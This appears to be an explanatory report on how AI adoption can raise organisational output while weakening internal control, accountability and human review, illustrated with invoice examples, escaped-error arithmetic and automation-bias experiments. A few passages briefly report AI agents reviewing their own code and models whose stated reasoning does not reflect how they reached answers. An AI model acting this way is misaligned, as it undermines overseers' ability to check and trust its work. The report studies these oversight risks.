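# How organisations can gain output from AI while losing control, accountability and critical oversight

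## What do control, accountability and critical oversight mean inside an organisation?

Organisations adopt artificial intelligence (AI) mostly to produce more software and reports, decide more claims and applications, and process more payments. They can succeed and at the same time become less able to check the work, explain it or say who is accountable for it. The terms for what they lose predate AI. For decades, auditors have written about internal control and scholars of government about accountability. More recently, researchers who study AI companies have tried to define oversight precisely enough to measure it.

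### Internal control

Internal control is the policies, checks and procedures that give an organisation reasonable, but not absolute, assurance that its operations, reports and legal compliance are sound. A widely used definition comes from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a private body funded by five American associations of accountants, auditors and finance executives. Its *Internal Control – Integrated Framework* (2013) defines internal control as a process that an organisation's board, managers and staff operate, so it depends on what people do as well as on manuals and forms. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, has adapted the framework for public bodies. GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025) lists what can defeat even a well-designed system, including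 human error, poor judgement, managers who override the rules and employees who collude.

COSO divides internal control into five components. A restaurant has all of them:

- The control environment is the standards, structures and example that come from the top. An owner who pays for her own meals shows the staff that the till rules apply to everybody.
- Risk assessment means working out what could go wrong and how much it would matter. Before the summer the owner thinks about the temporary waiters, who do not know the prices and will handle cash.
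- Control activities are the actions that reduce those risks. Two people count the till at closing time and both sign the sheet.
- Information and communication means getting reliable facts to whoever needs them. The owner tells the evening shift about a price change before the doors open, and the shift has a way of telling her that the till keeps jamming.
- Monitoring means checking that the checks happen and work. Once a month the owner pulls out a few till sheets and compares the signatures with the rota.

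All five components have to function together. If a restaurant has a rule about counting the till but no monitoring, the manager does not know whether anybody counts it. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) keeps the same components for organisations that use AI.

### One invoice, from receipt to payment

A preventive control stops an error before it takes effect, while a detective control finds it afterwards. The value of a detective control depends on how quickly somebody corrects the error. GAO advises managers to consider preventive controls first because they generally use resources more efficiently.

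Both kinds appear in the handling of an ordinary invoice. Suppose an office with no AI orders twelve desks at £400 each. The facilities manager raises a purchase order, a numbered form that records what the office has agreed to buy and at what price. When the van arrives, the storekeeper counts eleven desks and writes "eleven" on the delivery note. A week later the supplier sends an invoice for £4,800.

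An accounts clerk compares an invoice with the purchase order and the delivery note. The price matches but the quantity does not, so he holds the invoice and asks for a corrected one. When the corrected invoice arrives, for £4,400, he enters it in the ledger. The accounting software rejects any invoice number it already holds for that supplier, so the office cannot pay the same bill twice. The finance manager then reads the papers and authorises the payment, which is within her £5,000 limit. The treasurer, the only person who can send money from the bank account, releases it. All the controls so far are preventive.

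The detective controls look for errors after the money has gone. At the end of the month, a bookkeeper who had no part in the purchase compares the bank statement with the ledger, line by line. This reconciliation would expose a £4,800 payment entered as £4,400. Once a year, someone also checks past payments for money to recover. If the storekeeper had signed for twelve desks without counting them, both checks would probably have missed the mistake, because all the papers would have shown the same wrong figure. An error that passes every check and takes effect is called an escaped error.

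Segregation of duties means splitting a task so that no one person or system can both carry it out and approve it. GAO separates the jobs of authorising a transaction, processing and recording it, reviewing it, and handling the money or goods. A clerk who could do all four could invent a supplier and pay himself. The split also helps against honest mistakes, since the reviewer sees the papers fresh. Two people who collude can still defeat it. An office of three may not have enough staff to split the work, in which case GAO expects managers to find a substitute. For example, the owner of a small firm might open the bank statements herself.

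The purchase leaves an audit trail: the order, the delivery note, both versions of the invoice, the finance manager's dated approval and the bank's record of the payment. Two years later, a stranger could use these records to work out who did what and why.

That stranger may well be an internal auditor. The *Three Lines Model*, revised in 2020 by the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), describes how organisations divide control work. The first line is the people who run a process, who in this office are the facilities manager, the storekeeper, the clerk, the finance manager and the treasurer. The second line sets and monitors risk limits and challenges the first. Here that is the financial controller, who chose the £5,000 limit and reviews each quarter's invoices that came in just under it. Internal audit is the third line. It answers to the board, not to the managers whose work it examines,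 and it should not give assurance on anything it has recently run. The lines are meant as roles, not departments, so one person may have duties in both the first and the second. The IIA also concedes that second-line staff are never fully independent of management, whatever their reporting lines.

An organisation can automate work without losing control of it. GAO regards automated controls as generally more reliable than manual ones because they are less prone to human error. It accepts automatic approval of low-risk payments, provided that managers keep the rules up to date and a person reviews whatever the system flags. But an office also relies on knowledge that no procedure records. For example, a clerk who has paid the same supplier for years would notice a new bank account number, or a desk at twice the usual price.

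### Accountability

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article about the institutions of the European Union, Mark Bovens defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The forum is whoever can demand an account, such as a superior, a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify what he or she did, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Accountability therefore needs an identifiable person or body who can be asked to answer.

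Scholars have disagreed about whether accountability requires the possibility of consequences. Some think explanation and debate are enough. Bovens included possible consequences in his definition, even if none are ever imposed, because without that possibility the finance manager who explains the overpayment is only passing on information. Transparency falls short for a related reason. An office could publish every invoice it pays, but if no particular body examined them, nobody would have answered for the payments.

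Accountability is narrower than control. Orders, budgets and passwords direct or limit people's actions in advance, without anyone having to justify anything. Accountability means having to answer for what one has already done, although people who expect questions often act differently from the start.

In large organisations it is hard to identify the person who should answer for a decision, a difficulty known as the problem of many hands. Decisions cross many desks, rules outlast the people who wrote them, and outsiders cannot tell who contributed what. Bovens wrote that an organisation's conduct often results from "the interplay between fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". A forum can hold the whole organisation to account, or its head, or every member alike, or each individual in proportion to his or her part. Bovens thought individual accountability the most morally adequate,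 but it also requires the most from an organisation's records. Segregation of duties makes the problem worse because it deliberately involves more people in each payment. The office can manage this because its audit trail shows who did what.

Managers remain responsible for work they contract out. If an agency hires a firm to process its payments, GAO still holds the agency's own managers responsible for whether the controls are effective.

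### Critical oversight and the oversight gap

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) is about companies that use AI to do AI research. It defines people as having oversight of that research to the extent that they understand the process and exercise informed control over it to get the desired results, for example by reviewing AI outputs for errors. Oversight in this sense requires more than accountability, since a manager can be accountable for an invoice that she never understood.

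Critical oversight means understanding a piece of work well enough to question it and having the authority to change or stop it. In an accounts office, a finance manager who signs forty invoices in ten minutes has the authority to stop a payment but does not understand the invoices well enough to question them. A trainee who sees that the desks on one invoice cost too much, but cannot hold the payment, lacks the authority.

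Oversight capacity is the expertise, time and tools available for checking work, whether or not anybody uses them. Chan and colleagues stress that capacity does not turn into oversight by itself, because an organisation may skip checks to save money or through negligence. What concerns them in the end is the oversight gap:

oversight gap = oversight the work needs − oversight it gets

An invented example shows how the review needed, the time available for it and the time spent on it can differ. Suppose 200 invoices a month need ten minutes of review each, or about 33 hours. The finance team has 40 hours available but spends only 20, leaving a gap of 13 hours that it has the capacity to close. If the number of invoices doubles and nothing else changes, the need rises to 67 hours and the gap to 47, which the team could not close even by using all 40 hours. Hours are a crude measure, because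 a reviewer who has forgotten what desks cost achieves less in ten minutes than one who knows.

Work needs more oversight when errors are frequent or the stakes are high, as well as when there is more of it. Chan and colleagues suggest that AI could narrow the gap by freeing people's time for checking, leaving fuller logs than human workers do and providing new checking tools. It could also widen the gap by leaving fewer people with hands-on knowledge of the work. They propose metrics to find out which effect is larger, because there is little evidence on, for instance, how often human reviewers miss errors that AI introduces.

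### Why organisations notice lost control late

Managers get routine figures on output, such as the number of invoices paid, the days each one took and the cost of processing it. They have no comparable figure for control. They can see that invoices were signed off, but a signature looks the same whether or not anyone read the invoice. Often they learn that a control was weak only when something it should have stopped gets through. Output can therefore rise while control falls, without any regular report showing it.

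Company accounts from before the spread of generative AI give some idea of how long weak controls can stay hidden. Under section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, companies listed in the United States must report whether their controls over financial reporting are effective. Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, studied companies that later had to correct errors in their published accounts that were traced to weak controls. Only a minority had acknowledged the weaknesses when the errors occurred, and that share fell over time.

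A further study by the same two researchers and Biyu Wu covered 659 companies that corrected their accounts between November 2004 and the end of 2010. According to Global Compliance News, 134 of them had reported serious control weaknesses before announcing the correction, and another 314 disclosed a weakness afterwards. So only 30 per cent of the 448 companies that admitted to weak controls did so before announcing the correction.

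All of these companies had already failed publicly, so the figures cannot show how common weak control is among companies whose accounts were right. Some of the companies that reported no weaknesses may also have known about them. The American Accounting Association noted in its release on the study that penalties were more likely for companies that had reported their weaknesses beforehand, which gave managers a reason to keep quiet. Still, these companies had a legal duty to look for weaknesses. Most organisations have no such duty over the controls on their everyday work, and they presumably discover weaknesses even later.

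Losing control is also different from having an AI system that malfunctions. Auditors already draw this distinction. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for auditing companies listed in the United States. Under its standard *AS 2201*, a company can have a material weakness, meaning a flaw that could well let a serious misstatement through, even when its accounts contain no such misstatement. For example, if the finance manager goes on holiday and leaves her password with the clerk, he might enter and approve every invoice for a fortnight, honestly and correctly. The accounts are right, but the clerk has approved his own work, and the treasurer has released payments that the finance manager never approved. Control can also hold when a machine fails. If a scanner reads £4,400 as £44,000, the comparison with the purchase order stops the payment, and the clerk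 corrects the figure.

An AI system that approved every invoice correctly for a year would leave the office in the same position as the clerk with the password did. If the system makes fewer mistakes than people did, its work may need less oversight, as Chan and colleagues allow, but the office has to know the error rate before relying on it. It can measure that rate by having people who can tell a wrong approval from a right one check a sample of the approvals against the paperwork. If it has stopped doing this, it can report only that it knows of no errors that year.

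## How can output rise while checking falls behind?

Most office work has taken longer to produce than to check. A programmer might spend two days writing a change to a payment system, and a colleague might spend an hour reading it. Osmani (2026) points out in *Agentic Code Review* that this let reviewers keep up with authors, although nobody had planned it that way. AI can cut the two days to minutes, but the colleague still reads at the same speed.

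Most of the evidence about what happens next comes from software development, because programmers took up AI early and their tools record who wrote each change, who reviewed it and when.

### Why review becomes the slow step

In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl described how much a computer gains when only part of its work gets faster. The same reasoning, which engineers call Amdahl's law, applies to an office. If one stage takes up a fraction f of the total time and becomes s times faster, and nothing else changes, then

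overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s)

Suppose a job takes five days, one of which is spent writing, so f is 0.2. If AI makes the writing 20 times faster, the job takes 4.05 days and the overall speed-up is only 1.235. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in hardware design, uses this result to warn against judging a whole process by one stage. Even instant writing would leave four days of other work, so the speed-up could not exceed 1.25. The law assumes that the stages follow one another and that only the writing gets faster. Where AI also speeds up debugging or testing, the gain is larger.

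Amdahl's law concerns how long a single job takes. When jobs keep arriving, a slow stage also creates a queue. Armin Ronacher's essay *The Final Bottleneck* (2026) gives the example of OpenClaw, an open-source project with more than 2,500 proposed changes waiting. A longer queue does not help if work arrives faster than people can deal with it, and many waiting changes go out of date. Ronacher's remedy is to slow the inflow. The Pi project, for example, automatically closes proposals from anyone its maintainers do not already trust.

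*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a widening gap between the cost of automating a task and the cost of verifying the result. Automation gets cheaper as computing power grows, while the cost of verification depends on scarce experts and on how long mistakes take to show. As the gap widens, firms have more incentive to use work they haven't verified. The argument is theoretical, but it explains why a shortage of reviewers need not limit output. A team can leave the extra work in a queue, read it less carefully or accept it unread.

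Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, gives a formula for the share of work that an organisation can check. Machines can fully handle a share m of the checking, and the rest needs people:

share checked = m + (1 − m) × (human capacity ÷ human checking needed)

The share cannot exceed 1. If m is 0.2 and the staff can do half of the human checking, the organisation checks 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60 per cent. If the volume of work doubles, the staff can do only a quarter of it, and the share falls to 40 per cent. If m is 1, as it might be for a sum that software can recalculate, volume makes no difference.

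Reviews can also become less thorough even when their number keeps up with the work. Gan studied ICLR, a large machine-learning conference where researchers review one another's papers. The number of reviews has kept pace with submissions, at about four per paper since 2021. But reviews have become shorter since 2022, and reviewers have reported less confidence in their judgements. Gan's data do not establish that AI caused this.

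### Counting the errors that escape

A hypothetical team makes 100 changes to its software each week. Five per cent are faulty, and reviewers catch 60 per cent of the faults in the changes they read. If they read all 100, they find 3 of the 5 faults and miss 2.

With AI the team makes 400 changes a week at the same fault rate, but its reviewers can still read only 100. Two faults escape from those, as before. The other 300 changes contain 15 faults that nobody looks for, which makes 17 in all. Output has risen 4 times and escaped errors have risen 8.5 times. The general rule is:

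escaped errors = fault rate × (changes made − catch rate × changes read)

To hold escapes at 2 without more review, the team would need AI-written changes to have a fault rate of about 0.6 per cent (2 ÷ 340), which is 8.5 times lower than the rate for the old changes. Other remedies also help, but no single one in the table brings escapes back to 2.

| 400 changes a week | Escaped errors |
|---|---|
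| Reviewers read 100 | 17 |
| Better model halves the fault rate | 8.5 |
| More reviewers read all 400 | 8 |
| Automated checks first remove 60% of faults | 6.8 |
| Automated checks, and reviewers read all 400 | 3.2 |
| All three remedies together | 1.6 |

Even if the team halved its fault rate, which would be a large improvement, it would still let through four times as many errors as it used to. The same thing can happen outside software. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of an agency that reviews applications. If AI triples the number of applications while better screening halves the error rate, harmful approvals rise by half, even though each decision is more reliable.

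Even with enough people to read everything, 8 faults would escape, because there are four times as many faults and reviewers still miss 40 per cent of them. Automated checks keep up with volume, but the 6.8 in the table depends on them catching a representative mix of faults. If they caught only the faults that reviewers would have found anyway, 8 would escape and the human reading would add nothing.

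More tests are not necessarily better tests. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents wrote tests about as often on tasks they failed as on tasks they solved. Several different tools may do better than one. Osmani reports that when an engineer ran four AI reviewers on 146 real changes, 93 per cent of the flagged places were flagged by only one reviewer. Some of those flags may have been false alarms, so the result does not show how many faults four tools would catch.

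The team could also use its reading time differently. If it sorted changes by risk and half of the faulty ones were among the 100 that people read, 14 faults would escape instead of 17. It could also skim all 400 changes, spending a quarter of the usual time on each. If skimming caught 15 per cent of faults, it would do as well as reading 100 changes properly and ignoring the rest, and if it caught more, it would do better.

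All these figures depend on the assumptions that every fault is equally harmful and that reviewers stay as careful as they were. The second assumption is doubtful because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

### What review records show

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) provide an unusually detailed record of human review as AI spread through the open-source projects of 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, in which their methods detected no AI-written changes, with the nine months to June 2026. By the end, they could trace AI in 17 per cent of changes. This is a minimum because many tools leave no mark.

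The amount of code that regular contributors submitted rose by a median of 183 per cent, from about 6,300 lines a quarter to 17,700. Over the same period, human comments per thousand lines fell by about half. The rate fell from about 4 to 1.8 on changes with no detected AI, and on changes with detected AI it was 1.4 by June 2026. Yet the share of non-AI changes that another person formally reviewed stayed near 80 per cent.

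Comments fell less per change than per line. The study's monthly figures imply that comments per reviewed non-AI change fell by about 22 per cent, from 1.45 to 1.13, while the average change grew by about 63 per cent. Much of the drop per line therefore comes from changes getting longer.

A low comment rate is a reason to look more closely, but it does not prove that people have stopped understanding the code. The line counts include generated files and files copied from elsewhere, which nobody would discuss line by line. Reviewers may also discuss changes in a chat or write a summary, and the study counted neither. Cleaner code needs fewer comments too. By October 2025, when AI was traceable in only about 3 per cent of changes, the comment rate on non-AI changes had already dropped by 28 per cent. Undetected AI may explain some of that drop, but the study's data cannot confirm this.

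A steady review rate proves even less, because it includes approvals by people who never read the code. Bodkin and colleagues accept that stable figures are not evidence of good understanding, and propose testing understanding directly by asking people to explain their work.

Their data also show much less review in a separate group of 42 accounts, which used automation, possibly involving AI, to submit very large numbers of changes. Other people reviewed about half of this group's changes in early 2024 but only a fifth in June 2026, while the group's share of all accepted changes tripled to 15 per cent. When the monthly counts for all groups are added together, the share of accepted changes that another person had reviewed fell from about 76 to 69 per cent. In the 332 projects that were active throughout, however, it rose slightly, to about 78 per cent, so the fall came from projects that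 were new or had only recently become busy.

Company records are less reassuring. Faros' *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) draws on two years of data from 22,000 developers. Faros, which sells software for tracking engineering work, compared each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. The median time in review rose by 442 per cent, and changes took 157 per cent longer to get a first look. Changes that teams accepted with no review also rose, by 31 per cent. This is only a correlation, and other things may have changed at these companies while AI use grew.

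Developers describe the same pressure. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, sponsored by CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review. Some 45 per cent named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Only 26 per cent were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human ones, and 47 per cent said their organisations relied on AI agents to review code that the same agents had written.

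So far, there is only weak evidence that AI review clears the queue. *AI Review Bots Didn't Shorten the Pull Request Queue, Microsoft Study Finds* (Pipeline Mag, 2026) describes a Microsoft-affiliated survey of 2,590 developers at a large software company. The developers rated AI review as faster and better, but those who used it were no less overloaded with changes to review than those who did not. This may be because busier teams are more likely to adopt the tools. *Use of AI has us creating more code than we can review* (LeadDev, 2026) describes a different survey, in which 24 per cent of respondents said AI saved time in reviews, 29 per cent said reviews took longer, and 47 per cent saw no change.

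### How faulty is AI-written code?

The arithmetic above depends heavily on the fault rate, and nobody has a good general figure for it. CodeRabbit compared 320 open-source changes that people wrote with AI and 150 that they wrote alone. LeadDev reports 10.83 issues per AI-assisted change against 6.45 per human one, a ratio of about 1.7. CodeRabbit has an interest in finding faults, and AI-assisted changes tend to be longer, which may explain part of the gap. The issues range from serious security holes to poor readability.

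A much larger study, *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, 2026), examined 302,600 commits, or saved sets of changes, that AI assistants had written in 6,299 public projects. Liu ran static analysis, which looks for suspicious patterns without running the program, on the code before and after each commit to attribute particular problems to the AI and follow them over time. In the latest version of the projects, 22.7 per cent of these problems remained. This shows that many defects last well beyond review, but without the same figure for human code, it does not show that AI does worse.

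Faros reports that high AI use came with 29 per cent more bugs and 243 per cent more incidents per accepted change, where an incident is a failure in software already in use. The incident figure is hard to reconcile with the rest of Faros's data, so the smaller increase in bugs is easier to believe. Monthly incidents rose by 58 per cent and the number of changes each developer completed rose by 16 per cent, which together would imply about 36 per cent more incidents per change. The figures may come from different groups of companies, since Faros used any measure for which at least six companies had data.

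Google's DORA research programme, which surveys thousands of technology workers, found a similar trade-off. *DORA 2025* (Harvey, 2025) reports that AI speeds up delivery but often reduces stability.

All of this evidence describes code from models that newer ones have replaced, and the fault rate may well have fallen since. But in the worked example, a company that quadrupled its output without adding review would let through 8.5 times as many errors even if the code were as good as the old human code. Closing CodeRabbit's 1.7-fold gap would therefore be far from enough to keep errors from rising.

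### Net gain

Whether the extra output is worth having depends on what it brings in and what it costs to check and repair:

net gain = value of extra output − extra review cost − expected loss from extra escaped errors

Value here means what is left after paying for the AI tools. Expected loss is the number of extra errors that get past checking, multiplied by the average cost of each.

Suppose each change in the earlier example is worth £500, so the 300 extra changes are worth £150,000 a week. If an escaped error costs £8,000 on average, the 15 extra errors cost £120,000, leaving a net gain of £30,000. If the team pays £100 per change to have people read the other 300, it spends £30,000 on review, but only 6 more errors escape than before AI. Those errors cost £48,000, so the net gain rises to £72,000. If an escaped error cost £12,000, the team would lose £30,000 a week without the extra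 review and gain £48,000 with it. The team makes 400 changes either way, so a report that counted only changes would not show the difference.

Counting volume also overstates the gain when the extra work is worth less than the old. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Position: Adopting AI in Practice Does Not Guarantee the Productivity Boost*, observe that an organisation will measure large gains if its targets are things AI can easily multiply, such as documents or rewritten code. Bhati suggests instead counting a change only after it has passed the necessary review, testing, security and operational checks, and recording the cost of those checks alongside it. Bhati has not tested this proposal in a company.

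The best measurements show that AI increases the amount of code developers write more than the amount of software users receive. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted AI with a similar one from a year earlier. Adopting the full range of tools, up to agents that work alone, raised the number of commits (saved code changes) by 180 per cent, the number of projects each developer worked on by 50 per cent, and the number of releases, the versions that users receive, by 30 per cent. They also found more new apps in four app marketplaces, but no increase in total use.

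Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by weak links, meaning that later stages still need people and AI output is a poor substitute for their effort. This suggests that human review still slows work, but it is limited evidence of control because a single release can contain far more code than it used to, and the researchers could measure quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads. Their data also leave out most software that companies write for internal use.

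A Harvard study of several hundred firms found that AI agents increased the code developers produced but not the software their companies shipped, according to Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026). The November update covers 720,542 engineers, and *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) cites it to support the view that code now arrives faster than people can read it. Osmani cites data from the analytics firm GitClear showing that daily AI users produced about four times as much code as non-users. Those users' output was about 12 per cent higher than their own a year earlier, and GitClear thinks some of that gain reflects stronger developers choosing to use AI.

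AI can still make people more productive. Bhati cites three randomised field experiments with 4,867 developers, in which AI assistance raised the number of completed tasks by 26 per cent. Such experiments are better evidence of cause and effect than company records. But the number of completed tasks measures only output, and the formula also requires data on how much review the tasks took and what happened afterwards.

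Outside software, whoever receives AI-generated work often has to check it. *Why People Create AI "Workslop"* (Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock, 2026) uses "workslop" for AI-generated work that looks polished but leaves the recipient to sort it out. In a survey the researchers ran of 1,150 full-time employees in the United States, 41 per cent remembered a particular piece of workslop that had affected their own work. More than half admitted that at least some of the AI work they sent to colleagues was unhelpful, low-effort or of low quality. The researchers blame managers who tell overstretched staff to use AI without explaining what for.

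Fortune (2025) reported that recipients spent nearly two hours on each piece, which the researchers estimated to cost $186 a month per employee. Both numbers are based on people's own estimates of their time, and two of the three researchers work for BetterUp, a company that sells coaching to employers. Even so, the survey describes lost time that output figures leave out. If an analyst produces a report in ten minutes and three managers each lose an hour trying to understand it, the analyst's productivity rises, and no record connects the lost hours to the report.

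The same worker can feel more productive with AI and still spend hours fixing its output. In a survey by the software company Zapier, 92 per cent of workers said AI made them more productive, while 58 per cent spent at least three hours a week revising or redoing its output, according to Tech Newsday's *Survey shows workers spend up to 4.5 hours a week fixing "AI workslop"* (2026). Both can be true if AI saves more time than the repairs take, but a worker who only feels faster and keeps no record of repair time cannot know whether it does.

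People often do not know that a document they receive needs extra checking. The University of Melbourne's *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work* draws on a survey of 32,352 workers in 47 countries. More than a quarter said AI had increased their workload, pressure and time on mundane tasks, although many also reported being more efficient. Some 61 per cent had avoided revealing that they used AI, and 55 per cent had passed off its output as their own. A manager who believes a trusted colleague wrote a report will probably check it as lightly as that colleague's earlier work.

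## Do human reviewers still catch errors in AI work?

The worked example of 100 software changes assumed that reviewers catch 60 per cent of the faults in what they read. Organisations make a similar assumption when they put a human in the loop, requiring a person to review or approve an AI output before it takes effect. Experiments since the 1990s suggest that the actual catch rate varies widely and can be below half even among experts.

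### Automation bias

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, an accounts clerk might overlook a duplicate bill that the software failed to flag. In a commission error, the person follows a wrong instruction from the machine despite having evidence against it. The clerk might pay for twelve desks because the software reports a match, even though the delivery note in front of him lists eleven.

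*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on experiments from the 1990s, describes one in which 80 students ran a simple flight simulation. Half had a computer aid that announced events, such as a gauge entering its red zone, and told them which button to press. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that their gauges and map were always right. Over 100 events, the aid failed to announce 6 and gave a wrong instruction 6 times. On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the 6 unannounced events and followed 3.92 of the 6 wrong instructions. Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the same 6 unannounced events.

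Even so, students with the aid gave more correct responses overall, 88.7 compared with 83.7 for those without it. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events where the aid was right and about 6 fewer on the 12 where it was wrong. The aid would therefore have done more harm than good if a mistake on one of those 12 events had been more than about 1.8 times as harmful as a mistake on one of the other 88.

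In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka had some work in pairs, added the word "Verify" to some of the aid's instructions, and ordered one group to verify every instruction. None of these measures significantly reduced omission or commission errors. The second person in each pair also had sums to do, much as a second signatory in an office usually has other work. Training that explained the two kinds of error cut commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of 6 but made no difference to omissions.

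Another possible remedy is to make reviewers accountable, but in *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that doing this with pilots in simulated flights did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but this may be because careful pilots are more inclined to feel accountable. Bodkin and colleagues cite work from the same group when they predict that testing researchers' understanding will make them more careful. The experiment with pilots suggests that this will happen only if the tests change how people feel about their work, which is harder than announcing that somebody will check. Pilots were also likely to remember seeing signals that had never appeared, so a reviewer's sincere account of what she checked is weak evidence that she checked it.

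### Why a better system may get less scrutiny

Checking becomes less rewarding as errors become rarer:

average saving per check = chance of an error × chance of catching it × loss avoided

Suppose a check costs £6 of a reviewer's time, catches 60 per cent of errors and saves £500 whenever it catches one. At an error rate of 5 per cent, the average check saves £15. At 1 per cent it saves £3, which is less than it costs. The reviewer may stop looking before the error rate falls that low, because most of the saving from her effort goes to her employer. Reviewers who almost never see errors also get less practice at recognising them.

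In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua uses similar reasoning to conclude that a more accurate AI system can make final decisions worse. In his model, a reviewer who makes the effort always finds the right answer, but she makes the effort only when the AI seems likely enough to be wrong. Suppose she investigates a case only if that chance is above 10 per cent. If the AI is wrong 12 per cent of the time, she investigates every case and catches every error. If an upgrade cuts the figure to 8 per cent, she investigates none, and 8 per cent of the decisions are wrong. Further upgrades reduce errors again, so the results are worst when the AI has just become accurate enough for her to stop checking.

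In 2022 Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who each judged the mathematical ability of 44 job applicants. Dell'Acqua compared their judgements with the applicants' real test scores. Some recruiters had no AI. The others had AI that they knew was right about 75, about 85 or 100 per cent of the time.

| AI help | AI's own accuracy | Recruiters' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72% |
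| Weaker AI | 75% | 75% |
| Better AI | 85% | 74% |
| Perfect AI | 100% | 85% |

Recruiters without AI spent about 20 seconds on each application. Those with the weaker AI took about 10 seconds longer, while those with the better AI took no longer than those without AI. The effect on decisions is much less certain. The one-point gap between the two imperfect systems could easily be due to chance. The difference reached borderline significance only on a second measure, which also counted recruiters' confidence.

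Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the gap in accuracy would replicate, but he is more optimistic about the findings on time. He also points out that the descriptions recruiters read said one system had performed "well" and the other "very well", so the wording may have mattered more than the systems' accuracy.

The experiment is decent evidence that people look harder at AI they trust less, but it doesn't give companies a good reason to buy worse AI. *AI and ethics* (2024), from ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, rejects weaker AI for finance work where accuracy is critical. It recommends keeping ordinary controls such as reconciliations and checks of transactions against invoices.

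Trust seems to matter in everyday office work too. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) is a Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft survey of 319 people who used AI at work at least once a week. They gave 936 examples of that use and reported thinking critically in 59 per cent of them. They did so less often when they were confident that the AI could do the task, and more often when they were confident in their own ability. Some said they lacked time to check or thought checking was not part of their job, and others did not know the field well enough to improve the answer. These are people's own accounts, and they may have trusted AI most with tasks that needed little thought, so the survey cannot show that trust makes people careless.

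### Why prose is harder to judge than a score

Older AI tools often gave users a number, such as a 70 per cent risk that a suspect would reoffend. A police officer could ask how often the tool was wrong and consider things it had no data on, such as the suspect's new job. Relins and Birks (2026) argue in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* that this kind of review no longer works when a language model writes the whole assessment. The officer then has a document that reads like a colleague's memo, with no agreed standard for judging whether it is right. It can also mislead by leaving something out, even if every sentence is true.

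The reasons in such a memo can also mislead the officer. Relins and Birks cite research showing that a model's stated reasoning often does not reflect what produced its answer. They also cite experiments with nearly 77,000 people, in which methods that made language models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. The officer therefore cannot rely on good reasoning from a model as a sign of a good conclusion, as they could to some extent with a human colleague.

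Relins and Birks conclude that human review of this kind of work is incoherent, because to find an error the reviewer must know the correct analysis or work it out. If she already knows it, she did not need the AI, and if she has to work it out, the AI has saved her no effort.

Checking AI work often takes less time than writing it. An officer can compare a quotation in an AI summary with the witness statement in a minute. But a reviewer cannot find omissions by reading the output alone. To find out whether the summary left out an alibi, the officer has to read the whole statement, and then the AI has saved her only the typing.

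*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, treats it as plausible that fluent prose makes automation bias worse, but found no study that had tested this directly. There is more evidence about explanations. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education, adding them to AI advice does not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increases trust in wrong advice. People also defer to AI more when its output is harder to check.

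### What people do when the AI is wrong

*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were right, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists read 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. A real product that was wrong so often would probably lose its users' trust, so the figures are a poor guide to the size of the effect in a hospital.

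Management consultants had the same difficulty. Mollick describes an experiment at Boston Consulting Group in which researchers deliberately chose a problem the AI could not solve. Consultants got it right 84 per cent of the time on their own and 60 to 70 per cent of the time with AI.

AI has improved greatly since then, but experiments from 2026 still find that people miss many of its errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked AI ratings of teaching videos in which the researchers had planted errors. The experts caught 44 per cent of the errors and wrongly disagreed with 10 per cent of the correct ratings. They caught 55 per cent of the four-point errors but only 29 per cent of the two-point errors. They had also rated the videos themselves and rarely changed those ratings after seeing the AI's, so the AI's ratings, whether right or wrong, had little effect on the accuracy of their own.

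AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little human input, give the reviewer much more to check. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people did programming tasks with an agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes had hidden defects. People often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only general checks that did not expose the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it.

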